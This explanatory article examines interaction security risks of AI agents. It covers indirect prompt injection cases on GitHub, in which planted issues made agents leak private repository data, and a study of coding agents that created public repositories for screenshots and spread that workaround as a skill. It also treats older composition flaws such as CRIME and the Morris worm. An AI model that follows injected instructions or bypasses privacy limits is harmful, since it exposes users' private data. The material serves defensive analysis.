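# Anticipating security risks that arise when AI systems interact with other systems

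## What it means to anticipate a security risk between systems

An interaction risk is a security risk that comes from the connections between systems, and it can exist even when every part works as designed. Engineers dealt with such risks long before modern AI, but the risks matter more now because AI models read email, run programs, write to databases and exchange messages with one another, often with little supervision. Anticipating an interaction risk means knowing something useful about it before it does harm, such as what form it will take or where it will appear. Security researchers, safety engineers and forecasters disagree about how much anyone can know in advance and how to find it out.

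In May 2025, two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such a risk on GitHub, a website where programmers keep code in public or private folders called repositories. They set up a test account with several private repositories and a public one that held a simple Pacman game. They then linked the account to Anthropic's AI model Claude through a connector that GitHub supplies, which follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for plugging AI models into other software. Anyone may file an "issue", a bug report or request, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one as a stranger would. Willison reproduces part of the text in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. It contained a complaint that the project's author was too little known and a request to read the introductory file of every repository the author had and to add a chapter.

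The account's owner then asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude read them, opened the private repositories, and put what it found there into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could see it. According to Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the leaked material included the owner's salary and plans to move to South America. By default, the Claude application asks its user to approve each action, so a person could have stopped this, but many users turn the approvals off.

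The attack involved no software bug, so GitHub could not have fixed the problem by patching the connector's code. GitHub accepted an issue from a stranger, as it does every day, and the connector fetched files that the owner was allowed to see. Invariant Labs sells tools for catching such attacks and so has an interest in calling this one critical, but heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports that the attack used no bug in the connector.

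### How an AI agent works, and how text can steer it

Claude was acting here as an AI agent: an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps, usually by calling tools. A tool is a piece of software, such as an email client or a database, that the agent can call. The model itself only produces output. An ordinary program around it, the agent wrapper, does the rest, in a loop that Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, sets out in five steps:

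1. The user types a request, and the wrapper sends it to the model along with a list of the available tools and a description of each.
2. The model works out whether it needs a tool.
3. If it does, it writes a specially structured reply that names the tool.
4. The wrapper recognizes that reply, runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, without notifying the user.
5. The wrapper and the model repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model has what it needs. It then writes a normal answer, which the wrapper passes on.

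The problem arises at step 4, when the tool's result goes into the model's context, the text the model works from when it produces its next output. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that one tool's output can therefore affect which tool the model picks next and what the model sends to it. An agent's sequence of tool calls depends partly on the text it has received, whereas in a conventional program a programmer fixes the possible sequences beforehand.

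Some of that text may come from an attacker. Rescorla explains that the model receives the user's instructions and the material the user wants handled as a single stream, and that the markers separating them do not reliably keep the model from treating material as instructions. If a user asks a model to rate a paper from 1 to 10, and the paper contains a line telling the reader always to rate it a 10, the model may do so. In 2025 a researcher found hidden lines of this sort in 18 papers on a preprint site, though it is unclear whether they worked. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. An AI system reads material with instructions hidden in it and follows them as if its user had given them. Rescorla judged in July 2026 that nobody knows a robust defense, and that one may be infeasible with current model designs.

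On the first pass of the loop in the GitHub case, the model calls the tool that lists issues, and the stranger's text enters the context. With that text present, the model calls the tool that reads repositories, which adds the owner's private data to the context. Then the model calls the tool that opens a pull request. The harm comes from the sequence of calls, since the owner might have wanted any one of them on another day.

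### Interaction risk and component flaws

One could dispute the claim that no part was at fault and blame the model. A model that never followed instructions from strangers would not have leaked anything, and the version of Claude that Invariant Labs used, though recent and heavily safety-trained, still followed a fairly crude prompt injection.

However, changing the connections stops the leak even if the model stays the same. Willison names three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible, which are access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even though the model is just as vulnerable. Invariant Labs proposes a rule of this type, under which an agent may access only one repository per session. The rule changes neither the model nor GitHub's connector. So the model's weakness is real,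 but whether it leads to a leak depends on what the model is connected to. *GitInject* (2026), a paper on agents that help build and test software, describes the same combination in these agents, which read text from anonymous contributors while holding keys to the repository and permission to run commands.

If a flaw lies in one component, such as a tool that an attacker has tampered with, removing or repairing that component fixes the problem, and a careful inspection of it might have found the flaw. By contrast, inspecting each part of the GitHub setup separately would show a website, a connector and a model with a known weakness, but not the leak.

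Safety engineers have seen this pattern in machines without AI. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the device worked as designed and disabled them, because the ferries were moving them with their engines off. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Another example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected the signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements, and the software shut the engines down 40 meters above the surface. Leveson and Thomas argue that analyzing parts separately and adding up the results cannot reveal accidents like these.

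### Three kinds of connection

AI systems most commonly connect to ordinary software and data, such as calendars, mailboxes, files and web pages. These connections can cause harm even without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting with the user's consent, but its email to the user's colleagues reveals the reason.

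That example is hypothetical, but something similar has happened at scale. *PixelLeak*, a study published by the security company Glow in September 2026, reports that AI coding agents had posted over 13,000 internal images from more than 300 organizations publicly on GitHub. Developers had asked the agents to show reviewers before-and-after screenshots of their changes. The agents work through text commands and could not use GitHub's image upload, which requires a web browser, so they hosted the images in public repositories instead. When Glow reproduced the behavior in its lab, the agent noted in its written reasoning that images in a private repository would appear broken to reviewers, so it created a public one. Some of the leaked images showed a utility company's billing records.

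The second kind of connection is between AI agents. The screenshot leak gives some idea of what this can add. Within a week, over a dozen agents working for several engineers at one software vendor had saved the workaround as a standing skill to use on every task. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that groups of agents carry risks distinct from those of any single agent. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network, and a small change in which agents are linked can alter how the whole group behaves. Security failures can also cascade from agent to agent. They complain that developers test their systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They also acknowledge that groups of advanced agents were still rare when they wrote, so their catalogue mostly describes what could happen.

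AI systems also connect to infrastructure and institutions, which raises the stakes and the number of parties involved. Hammond and colleagues found that groups of agents were already trading large financial assets and recommending actions to military commanders, and they expected similar uses in energy and transport networks. Rescorla counts five parties in software that writes up a doctor's appointment: the patient, the health care provider, the transcription company, the company behind the AI model, and the company that runs the records system. The patient, whose secrets are at risk, has no dealings with the transcription company. If many institutions rely on one model, a flaw in it can also produce a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a part or a flaw.

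### Threats, hazards and boundaries

Security and safety engineers use different words for the elements of these stories. The *threat* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, collects official definitions, several of which describe a threat as a circumstance or event that could harm an organization or person through an information system. A vulnerability is a weakness that the source of a threat can exploit. Hazard is a term from safety engineering, and *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines it as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions.

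In the GitHub demonstration, the threat was a stranger filing a malicious issue, and the vulnerability was the model's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads. The hazard was a state in which an agent had private data in its context and could also write in public. The screenshot leak involved much the same hazard but no attacker, so someone looking for risks who began by asking who might attack could easily have missed it.

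Much security work begins by asking who might attack. A threat model states who might attack a system, what they can do and what must be protected. It also puts some dangers out of scope, because nearly every system will fall to an attacker with enough resources, as Rescorla and Korver (2003) observe in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*. Their guide, written for people who draft internet standards, describes what threat models usually assumed at the time, which was that the attacker controls almost everything sent over the network but has not compromised the computers at either end. An agent undermines the second assumption, because a malicious issue can arrive over a perfectly secure channel and still make the agent that reads it act for the attacker. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which presents the security design of the Agentic Workflows product, therefore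 assumes that the agent itself will try to read and write things it should not.

The last term is trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parts that trust each other to different degrees. Programs in GitHub's automation service normally share one zone of trust. For Agentic Workflows, GitHub moved the agent into its own sealed compartment, kept passwords out of it, and held back the agent's output until filters had checked it. These measures put boundaries around the agent, but there is no dependable boundary inside the model's context, because the owner's request and the stranger's issue arrive in the same stream.

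### Five things one might anticipate

"They should have seen it coming" can mean several things, and a method that delivers one of them may be useless for another.

| What one might anticipate | The question | What an answer could look like for agents on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of failure | What goes wrong? | An agent copies private data to a public page |
| Place | In which system, at which connection? | A workflow that answers public issues and can also read private repositories |
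| Timing | When, or after what change? | Within months of the product's launch |
| Probability | How often, out of how many chances? | One leak in so many thousand agent sessions |
| Damage | How much do people lose? | An introductory file, or a client's payment records |

GitHub anticipated a kind of failure in its Agentic Workflows without identifying where it would occur. Its March 2026 account of the product warned that an agent compromised by prompt injection could leak secrets through public issues, pull requests and comments. Four months later, the security company Noma demonstrated such a leak in a proof of concept. Levi's *GitLost*, Noma's account, describes a workflow in which the agent replied to each newly assigned issue with a comment and had permission to read the organization's other repositories. Noma planted an issue disguised as a request from a sales executive, and the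 agent posted the contents of a private file in a public comment. It is hard to see how GitHub could have identified every vulnerable workflow in advance, because customers write the workflows and choose what each may read. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that Noma considered the flaw impossible to fix in code and suggested a warning in the product's documentation instead.

A forecast of the kind of failure can also be more or less specific. After the 2025 demonstration, GitHub (2025) began to scan what agents send to and fetch from public repositories for credentials such as access keys. That is a sensible defense against leaked keys, but it would miss a salary or the text of an introductory file. By then it was easy to forecast that agents would leak private data, but a defender needed to forecast that they would leak ordinary prose, which no credential scanner would flag. The March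 2026 account described planned controls based on whether a repository was public or private, which suggests that GitHub's engineers had seen the gap but had not yet closed it.

Knowing where a risk arises also helps people decide where to look. In 93% of Glow's cases, the images were in repositories that employees, or agents acting for them, had created under the employees' own usernames, outside the company accounts that a security team would normally audit.

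Probability is even harder to estimate. Glow's count of 13,000 images can't be converted to a rate unless someone also knows how many times agents handled screenshots without leaking them. The same kind of failure can also cause different amounts of damage. It exposed a test file in Noma's case and, in one of Glow's, a financial firm's screen for withdrawing a named client's dollars. The NIST guide that InterPARES Trust quotes treats risk as a function of both adverse impact and likelihood. Methods of anticipation are better judged on the two separately, because an analyst can often say how bad a leak would be with no idea how likely it is.

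Researchers disagree about how many of the five anyone can have before deployment. Some say nobody can foresee interaction risks in detail, while others reply that people foresee them well enough and then fail to act. Among those who look for a method, one group derives the risks from a system's design. Another wants scenarios, detailed accounts of how events could unfold, before anyone attaches probabilities, and a third thinks experts can supply usable probabilities now. Experimenters distrust predictions made without testing and would rather build the connected system and attack it. Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI creates new kinds of interaction risk or mostly repeats old ones, such as the "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. It also depends on how accurate past forecasts have been, including the early warnings about prompt injection.

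## The view that such risks cannot be foreseen in detail

People who hold this view rarely deny that one can guess the kind of failure, such as an agent leaking data. They claim that its place, timing, probability and often its mechanism cannot be known until people have connected the systems and used them for a while. Their arguments draw on the history of technology, the way attackers learn, the sociology of accidents and mathematics. An old leak in web browsers is a good test of these arguments because it arose from two parts that were each sound, and because engineers recorded who suspected what, and when.

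### A leak from compression and encryption

When a browser requests a page, it sends the page's address and a cookie, a short secret text that the website uses to recognize a logged-in user. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, encrypts the request so that an eavesdropper cannot read it. Earlier versions of TLS could also compress the request first, to save bandwidth. Neither step reveals the cookie by itself, but encryption usually leaves the length of a message visible, and compression makes that length depend on the content.

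In September 2012, the security researchers Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong presented CRIME, an attack that exploits this combination. ImperialViolet's *CRIME* (2012), a blog post by an engineer who worked on the fix for Google's Chrome browser, explains how it works. The compressor has basically two instructions: write out some characters, or go back a certain distance and copy characters from there. If the requested address contains part of the cookie, the compressor can copy that part, which takes less space and makes the request shorter. So an attacker who can watch the size of the encrypted traffic, and can make the victim's browser request addresses the attacker chooses, can test guesses about the cookie. A script inserted into any unencrypted page is enough to trigger the requests.

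The attacker guesses one character at a time, which makes an enormous difference. If a secret has 32 characters and each can take 16 values, guessing it whole could take 16³² attempts, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Guessing it character by character takes at most 16 × 32 = 512. In practice the signal is noisy, because the compressor also gives common characters shorter codes, so a wrong guess can produce a short message too. Gluck, Harris and Prado (2013), in *BREACH*, which applies the same trick to a website's replies, describe a way around this that Duong and Rizzo had devised. The attacker sends each guess twice, once directly after the text that precedes the secret and once with some padding in between. In their example, the secret follows the text "canary=":

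| Text the attacker sends | Size of the reply |
|---|---|
| canary=a{} | 99 |
| canary={}a | 100 |
| canary=b{} | 98 |
| canary={}b | 98 |

The letter b gives the smallest replies wherever it is placed, so it is just a common character. The letter a shortens the reply only directly after "canary=", so a is the next character of the secret. *CRIME Attack Uses Compression Ratio of TLS Requests as Side Channel*, a news report on the original attack, says that it needed as few as six requests per character of the cookie.

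### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, argued that anyone who wants to steer a technology faces a dilemma. People could easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet tell what its effects will be. By the time it is in wide use and they can see the effects, it is hard to change.

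The compression leak only partly supports the first half of the dilemma. *Compression side channel* (Kelsey, 2001), a message to a cryptography mailing list, described the leak eleven years before CRIME. Kelsey had tested it by using a few thousand chosen texts to extract 16- and 32-digit PINs from encrypted messages, and the right PIN was among his top 20 candidates about 60 to 70% of the time. *Transport Layer Security Protocol Compression Methods* (Hollenbeck, 2004), the standard that specified a working compression method for TLS, warned that the length of compressed data might reveal more than the length of the original.

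However, these warnings were not detailed enough to make anyone act. Kelsey thought most of his attacks were academic. Hollenbeck named no particular secret at risk, and wrote that nothing in the standard altered the threat model of TLS. Kelsey's attack required someone who could choose text sent alongside the secret. Browsers make this possible for strangers because they attach a user's cookies to requests triggered by someone else's script. One could not learn this about browsers by studying compression or encryption.

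By 2011 the suspicion had become more specific. According to the ImperialViolet post, its writer had asked on a mailing list whether SPDY, a newer protocol, could expose sensitive information by compressing headers, the part of a request that holds the cookie. He never found time to check. So engineers knew in 2001 what kind of failure was possible, and ten years later they had a good idea of where it might occur, a year before anyone demonstrated the attack. Collingridge was right that knowledge improves with use, but in this case some of it was available well before any harm occurred.

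ritter.vg's *Details on CRIME* (2012) estimated that about 42% of web servers supported TLS compression. Chrome and Firefox still shipped fixes before the attack's public presentation, mostly by switching compression off. Later versions of TLS dropped the feature, and the GnuTLS encryption library no longer supports it, according to its *Compression algorithms and the record layer*. Though the technology was established, it was easy to change because a few browser makers could decide the matter and few users missed the feature.

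BREACH was harder to stop because it exploits the compression of web pages themselves, a separate feature that websites use very widely. Gluck and colleagues could recover a security token from Microsoft's Outlook Web Access about 95% of the time, often in under 30 seconds. Disabling that compression would stop the attack but drastically slow websites, and they knew of no clean and practical solution. How hard it is to remove a risky connection thus depends on how much people rely on it. AI agents look more like this case, since reading strangers' messages is much of what people want an email agent for.

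### The time attackers need to learn

A new system may also look safe only because nobody has had time to study it. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, looked for this effect in ordinary software. They collected 700 released versions of 38 popular packages, including operating systems, browsers and servers, and matched them with exploitable flaws that became public between January 1999 and January 2008. For each version, they compared the time from release to the first reported flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second. Experience with ordinary bugs suggests that the first interval should be shorter, because users find the easy bugs early.

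Instead, the first interval was longer in 431 of the 700 versions, or 62%. Its median length was 110 days. The median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54, and 1.8 for major releases. Clark and colleagues call the first interval the "honeymoon" and attribute it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the new version. Their best evidence is that in 77% of cases, the first flaw reported in a version also affected earlier versions, so it had gone unreported through at least one release and was not easy to find. The ratio of the first interval to the second was also almost twice as high when the first flaw was new as when it was inherited, which suggests that attackers find flaws sooner in code they already know.

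The effect is fairly modest, though. If flaws came to light at random and at a constant rate, the first interval would still be the longer of the two in half of cases, and the median ratio would be 1. Some of the figures also seem inconsistent. The median ratio was 1.23 for open-source software and 1.48 for closed-source software, so the overall median should fall between the two, but Clark and colleagues give 1.54. They also measured discovery by public disclosure, so a flaw that an attacker found early and kept secret counts as undiscovered. A new version also has few users at first, which makes it a less attractive target whether or not anyone needs time to learn it.

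Even if attackers need time to find flaws, defenders may still be able to find them first. Most of the flaws were in old code, and a defender who had studied it as hard as the attackers later did might have found them. This argument is weaker for interaction risks. Clark and colleagues studied coding errors and excluded configuration errors, so they measured flaws inside components. A flaw in how a company connects its agents, mailboxes and permissions does not exist until the company connects them, and the company may change the arrangement the following week. The study's main lesson for interaction risks is that a few months without incidents are weak evidence that a new combination is safe.

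### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, gave a more general reason to expect surprises. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that the designers did not plan and that the operators cannot readily see or understand. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and with little slack, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that if a system has both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however careful everyone is. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent. Adding safety devices may not help, because they are extra parts that can interact with the rest.

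Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply this idea to AI in power grids, transport and other infrastructure. They argue that a small AI failure could spread to other sectors from electricity and communications networks, which serve as hubs. They think such systems will always produce surprises, even with better technology. Their argument draws on the literature on crises, but they offer no count of accidents to support it.

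AI agents clearly fit Perrow's idea of complexity, since an agent chooses its sequence of tool calls as it runs. Coupling is harder to judge, as the GitHub demonstration shows. A pull request is loosely coupled by design, because the proposed change waits until the project's owner accepts it, which protects the code. But the text of a pull request on a public repository is visible at once, so the coupling was tight for the owner's private data, which leaked before anyone could review what Claude had posted.

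Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because it gives no rate of accidents and people often recognize a system as complex and tightly coupled only after it has failed. Even if the theory is right, people may still be able to imagine how an accident might unfold. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how advanced AI changes security in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical attack on a power grid in some detail. An attacker corrupts a document source that an AI assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it. The new settings strain neighboring systems while other tools reuse the same false information. A real accident would probably differ in many details, but a grid operator could already respond to this scenario by checking where the assistant's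 documents come from.

### Why secure parts can make an insecure whole

The most exact version of this view comes from mathematics. An influential definition of secrecy, noninterference, applies to a system shared by people with high and low security clearances. It requires that nothing the high-clearance users do affects what the low-clearance users can observe. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) showed that this definition does not compose, meaning that two systems can each satisfy such a requirement and still leak information when connected.

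Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* illustrates the problem with a small device. In its simplest form, the device takes two secret inputs, H₁ and H₂, and scrambles them with a one-time pad P, which is a string of random bits. Let ⊕ stand for the operation that gives 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. The device then has a public output

L = H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ P

and it also sends a copy of the pad out on a secret line. Anyone who sees only L sees random bits, so the device is provably secure. Now suppose an engineer plugs the secret line that carries P into the secret input H₂. The public output becomes

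L = H₁ ⊕ P ⊕ P = H₁

because the pad cancels itself out, and the first secret input appears in public. The engineer connected a secret line only to another secret line, which looks perfectly safe.

The cause here is feedback, an output that returns as an input. McCullough conjectured that noninterference still holds when systems are combined without feedback, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved it in *The composability of non-interference*. But feedback is common in real systems. An AI agent's basic loop depends on it, since each tool's result goes back into the text from which the model picks its next call. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that two systems can be insecure when they run in parallel, even if each satisfies a condition enforced by several program-checking tools in practical use.

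In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no algorithm can predict, for every AI agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent has limited memory and running time, an algorithm can answer the question, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. They also prove that agents that are safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. These theorems rule out a test that works for all agents, but they leave open the possibility of proving that a particular agent, such as one with five tools and narrow permissions, will stay within certain limits. Franco and Gershenson also discuss relaxed notions of safety for practical use.

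### Counting the combinations

If parts can be safe alone and unsafe together, the combinations need checking too. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs of tools, which a team could feasibly test. But it also has 1,140 groups of three and 1,048,576 (2²⁰) subsets in total, and each additional tool doubles the number of subsets. Order can matter as well, and 20 tools allow 3.2 million possible sequences of just five calls.

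Testing each pair of tools is not enough. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can jointly reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, if that capability requires two others at once. A diagram that shows only which individual capabilities lead to which others will miss this. The proof is deliberately simple, with only three capabilities. Willison's three conditions for data theft are likewise dangerous only together. If three separate tools each supply one condition, all 190 pairs could pass inspection even though the full set can leak data.

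Still, Willison's conditions also suggest a way to avoid testing every combination of tools. One can ask three questions about each tool: whether it reads private data, whether it brings in text from strangers, and whether it can send data out. For 20 tools that makes 60 answers, which are enough to sort all of the million subsets with a single rule. The number of combinations makes testing them one by one impractical, but it is much less of a problem for someone who already knows what kind of failure to look for.

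No such shortcut exists for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, mentions an agent that books a hotel and a cab. Both bookings are ordinary, but together they could put a traveler in danger if the hotel is in an unsafe neighborhood and the cab arrives late at night. A person would see this danger as soon as someone mentioned it, but no rule about private data would cover it.

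### Properties that compose by design

The strongest objection to the mathematical argument is that some security properties do compose. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, worked out which secrecy properties still hold when systems are connected in different ways. When one system only passes its output to another, the four main properties he examined all hold. When there is feedback between the systems, only two are sure to hold. One is separability, which requires secret and public activity to run as if on two separate machines. Separability is very safe, but it rules out a lot of useful work, such as keeping a secret log of public activity.

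Other researchers found less strict properties that compose, meaning that a system built from parts with the property also has it. McCullough (1990) described one, called restrictiveness, in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, defined another that lets public activity influence secret activity but never the reverse, and proved that it composes.

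Cryptographers have a more ambitious approach, universal composability, which Ran Canetti introduced in 2001. A protocol meets this standard if, whatever other protocols are running, no outside observer can distinguish it from an ideal version in which a trusted party carries out the task. Such a protocol keeps its security guarantee when engineers build it into larger systems.

The guarantee covers only what the ideal version protects. An ideal secure channel normally still reveals the length of each message, because practical encryption does too. If someone compresses messages before sending them through the channel, their length becomes a clue to their content, and this contradicts no theorem. The compression leak shows that sound parts can make an unsound whole, but a designer could have derived it on paper, as Kelsey more or less did, by asking what the encryption left visible and how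 compression affected it.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, apply composition by design to AI agents to prevent "permission laundering", in which an agent passes the check on each tool but combines the tools to do something like read a confidential document, summarize it and send the summary outside. Their software sits between the agent and its tools and attaches to each piece of data a list of the places it may go. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result may go only to places on both lists. Suppose a confidential report may go to internal email and the company archive, while a web page may go anywhere. A summary of both may then go only to internal email and the archive, however many tools handle it.

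This would stop many leaks that nobody had predicted individually. But Jiang and colleagues limit their claim to explicit data flows that their software can monitor, and they assume that the tools' descriptions are trustworthy. The claim doesn't cover leaks through the length of a message or through an agent's decision whether to send one. Designers can guarantee a property across all combinations, but they have to choose the property first, which requires knowing what kind of failure they want to prevent.

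### Resilience instead of prediction

Those who doubt that prediction can go much further recommend preparing to be wrong. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for this in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation (predicting dangers and preventing them) with resilience (coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them). He argued that a society that spends heavily on preventing hypothetical dangers will often guard against the wrong ones and have less left for the danger that arrives. Collingridge came to a similar conclusion, favoring small steps, flexible designs and decisions that people could easily reverse.

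Thapa and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI in infrastructure, called "bounded deployment". An AI system gets narrow permissions and limited connections, its operators keep a way to undo its actions, and a person approves the important ones. Thapa and colleagues also propose judging systems partly by how long it takes to contain a failure after someone detects it. None of this requires predicting the particular attack. In the GitHub demonstration, a limit of one repository per session would have protected the private files even if whoever set the limit had not anticipated a malicious issue.

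The advice is also to couple systems slowly, with pauses in which a person can notice a problem. Sharma and Pursiainen want human approval before an AI system takes high-consequence steps such as restoring service after an outage. But they accept full automation for balancing the load on a power grid, which happens within milliseconds, too fast for people to help. Safety there depends on limits and fallbacks that engineers set beforehand. So resilience itself depends heavily on prediction in the most tightly coupled systems, where Perrow would expect the worst surprises.

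Resilience also works only if the first failure is survivable and somebody notices it. A website can cancel a stolen cookie and a company can replace a leaked access key, but nobody can make a salary or a diagnosis secret again, and deleting a public page doesn't delete the copies. Deaths in a long blackout are permanent too. Before relying on the ability to undo mistakes, a designer needs to know which losses can't be undone. That requires a forecast, but a relatively easy one, because it concerns the damage and not how it happens. A list of what an agent can read and which of its actions are irreversible would provide much of the necessary information. Where a loss would be permanent, the safest choice is to leave out the connection that makes it possible, though that also means losing whatever people wanted the connection for.

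## The view that the risks are foreseen but not acted on

Some security experts think that people exaggerate how hard these risks are to predict. In their view, somebody usually describes an interaction risk years before it does harm, and often describes a remedy too, but the people who could apply the remedy have little reason to do so. The best evidence comes from the early history of shared computers and the Internet, because the warnings survive in writing and we can compare them with what happened.

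### Shared computers and the first network

In the early 1960s, an organization could protect the secrets in a computer by locking the machine in a guarded room and clearing it between jobs. Time-sharing then let many people with no reason to trust one another use one machine at once from distant terminals. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, a 1967 paper for an open conference, Willis Ware asked whether a foreign government's intelligence service might target a computer network. Later that year, the Pentagon's research agency set up a task force on the problem, chaired by Ware.

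The Defense Science Board task force that wrote *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) thought that existing technology could make a system acceptably secure in a closed environment, where every user has a security clearance and works at a guarded terminal on protected lines. It concluded that existing technology could not secure a system in an open environment, where some users have no clearance and their terminals and lines are unprotected. The task force wanted the government to influence designers early, so that they would build security in from the start.

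Few designers could read this advice. The task force admitted that its report contained nothing a well-stocked technical library lacked, but classified it because readers might mistake it for official policy. RAND, the research institute where Ware worked, republished it openly in 1979. Ware (2000) later credited the report with launching computer security in the Defense Department. But James Anderson (1972), who had served on one of the task force's panels, judged in his *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force that the report had not had the intended impact.

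Anderson was mainly worried about malicious users, people with legitimate access who attack the system from inside. Commercial designers had assumed that misuse would be accidental and dismissed deliberate attacks as unrealistic for most of their customers. Anderson predicted that adding security to finished systems would fail. He also warned that networked computers accept each other's messages on the questionable assumption that the sender is secure, so an attacker who controlled one machine might compromise the whole network.

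He also told engineers to build a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or another program. Nobody should be able to tamper with it or bypass it, and it should be small enough to test completely. One operating system he examined had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and most of it ran with its memory checks suspended. Following his advice therefore meant designing a new system, which cost much more than a patch.

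The next warning came from inside the ARPANET, the Pentagon research network that was the forerunner of the Internet and had 37 nodes by 1973. In a one-page memo to its users, *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, Metcalfe (1973) complained that people still chose passwords such as their initials or their computer's name backwards. They were used to machines that an intruder had to visit in person, but now anyone with the right phone number could dial into the network without giving a name. In recent weeks, intruders had apparently crashed at least two major machines, and two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained the administrator's password for a third.

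### A flaw in how machines trusted each other

Robert Morris (1985), in *A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software*, gave a much more specific warning about a popular version of the Unix operating system from Berkeley and TCP, the protocol that delivers data over the Internet reliably and in order. Each Berkeley machine kept a list of other machines it trusted and ran commands from them without asking for a password. It recognized them by the source address on the incoming data, which the sender fills in and can falsify.

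One feature of TCP makes lying harder. When a machine receives a request for a connection, it replies with a starting number, and the caller has to send that number back. The reply goes to the address that the attacker has borrowed, so the attacker never sees it. However, the Berkeley software made the number easy to guess, because it went up by 128 every second and by 64 after each new connection. Morris's attack exploits this in five steps:

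1. The attacker floods a trusted machine with connection requests, so that it will ignore further messages.
2. The attacker opens an ordinary connection to the target and notes the starting number.
3. The attacker asks the target for another connection, giving the trusted machine's address as the source. The target replies to the trusted machine, which ignores the reply.
4. The attacker adds 64 to the number from step 2 and sends the result to the target, which now treats the attacker as the trusted machine.
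5. The attacker sends a command, and the target runs it.

This is a clear case of interaction risk. TCP's sequence numbers kept data in order, as TCP needed, and nobody had promised that they would be hard to guess. In *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”*, which reprints his 1989 paper on such attacks with later comments, Bellovin says the flaw was relying on the numbers for security. TCP's specification called for a faster counter, at about 250,000 steps a second, but Bellovin calculated that this would not have helped much. An attacker who could predict the timing to within 10 milliseconds would have only 2,500 values to try. At five seconds per guess, the attack would have a reasonable chance of working in about two hours.

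Berkeley's manuals had always admitted that this way of recognizing machines was very weak, but the attack got little attention outside Bellovin's paper until 1994, when Kevin Mitnick used it against the security researcher Tsutomu Shimomura. CERT issued an official alert in January 1995, and Bellovin (1995), in *More on the new CERT advisory*, pointed out that Morris had described the attack ten years earlier. Bellovin (1996), in *Defending Against Sequence Number Attacks*, published a fix that uses a cryptographic function to give each connection its own series of numbers. According to Network World's *Old bugs don't die* (2001), vendors had tried to correct the flaw after the 1994 attack but skipped this stronger fix as too hard, and a consulting company had found that the problem remained.

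### The Morris worm

In November 1988, between his paper and Mitnick's attack, Morris himself caused the Internet's first big security crisis. By then a graduate student at Cornell, he released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the worm infected up to 6,000 machines within hours and disrupted most of the country's major research centers. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, but GAO thought a few changes could have made it very destructive.

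Earlier warnings had covered some of the worm's methods. It guessed weak passwords, which Metcalfe had complained about, and it moved between machines that trusted each other, as James Anderson had feared. *The internet worm*, Peter Denning's 1989 analysis, drew attention to both problems. But the worm also got in through a coding error in a program that gives out information about users, and through a debugging feature in a mail program. A general warning about networks would not have led anyone to these faults in individual components.

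After the worm, the danger was hard to dismiss as hypothetical. The Pentagon's research agency soon funded an emergency response center, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. In July 1989 a GAO official told Congress that security had improved in many places, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*. Better login systems were also becoming available, but many machines kept their trust lists, so Mitnick's attack still worked six years later.

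### Hackers in the Senate

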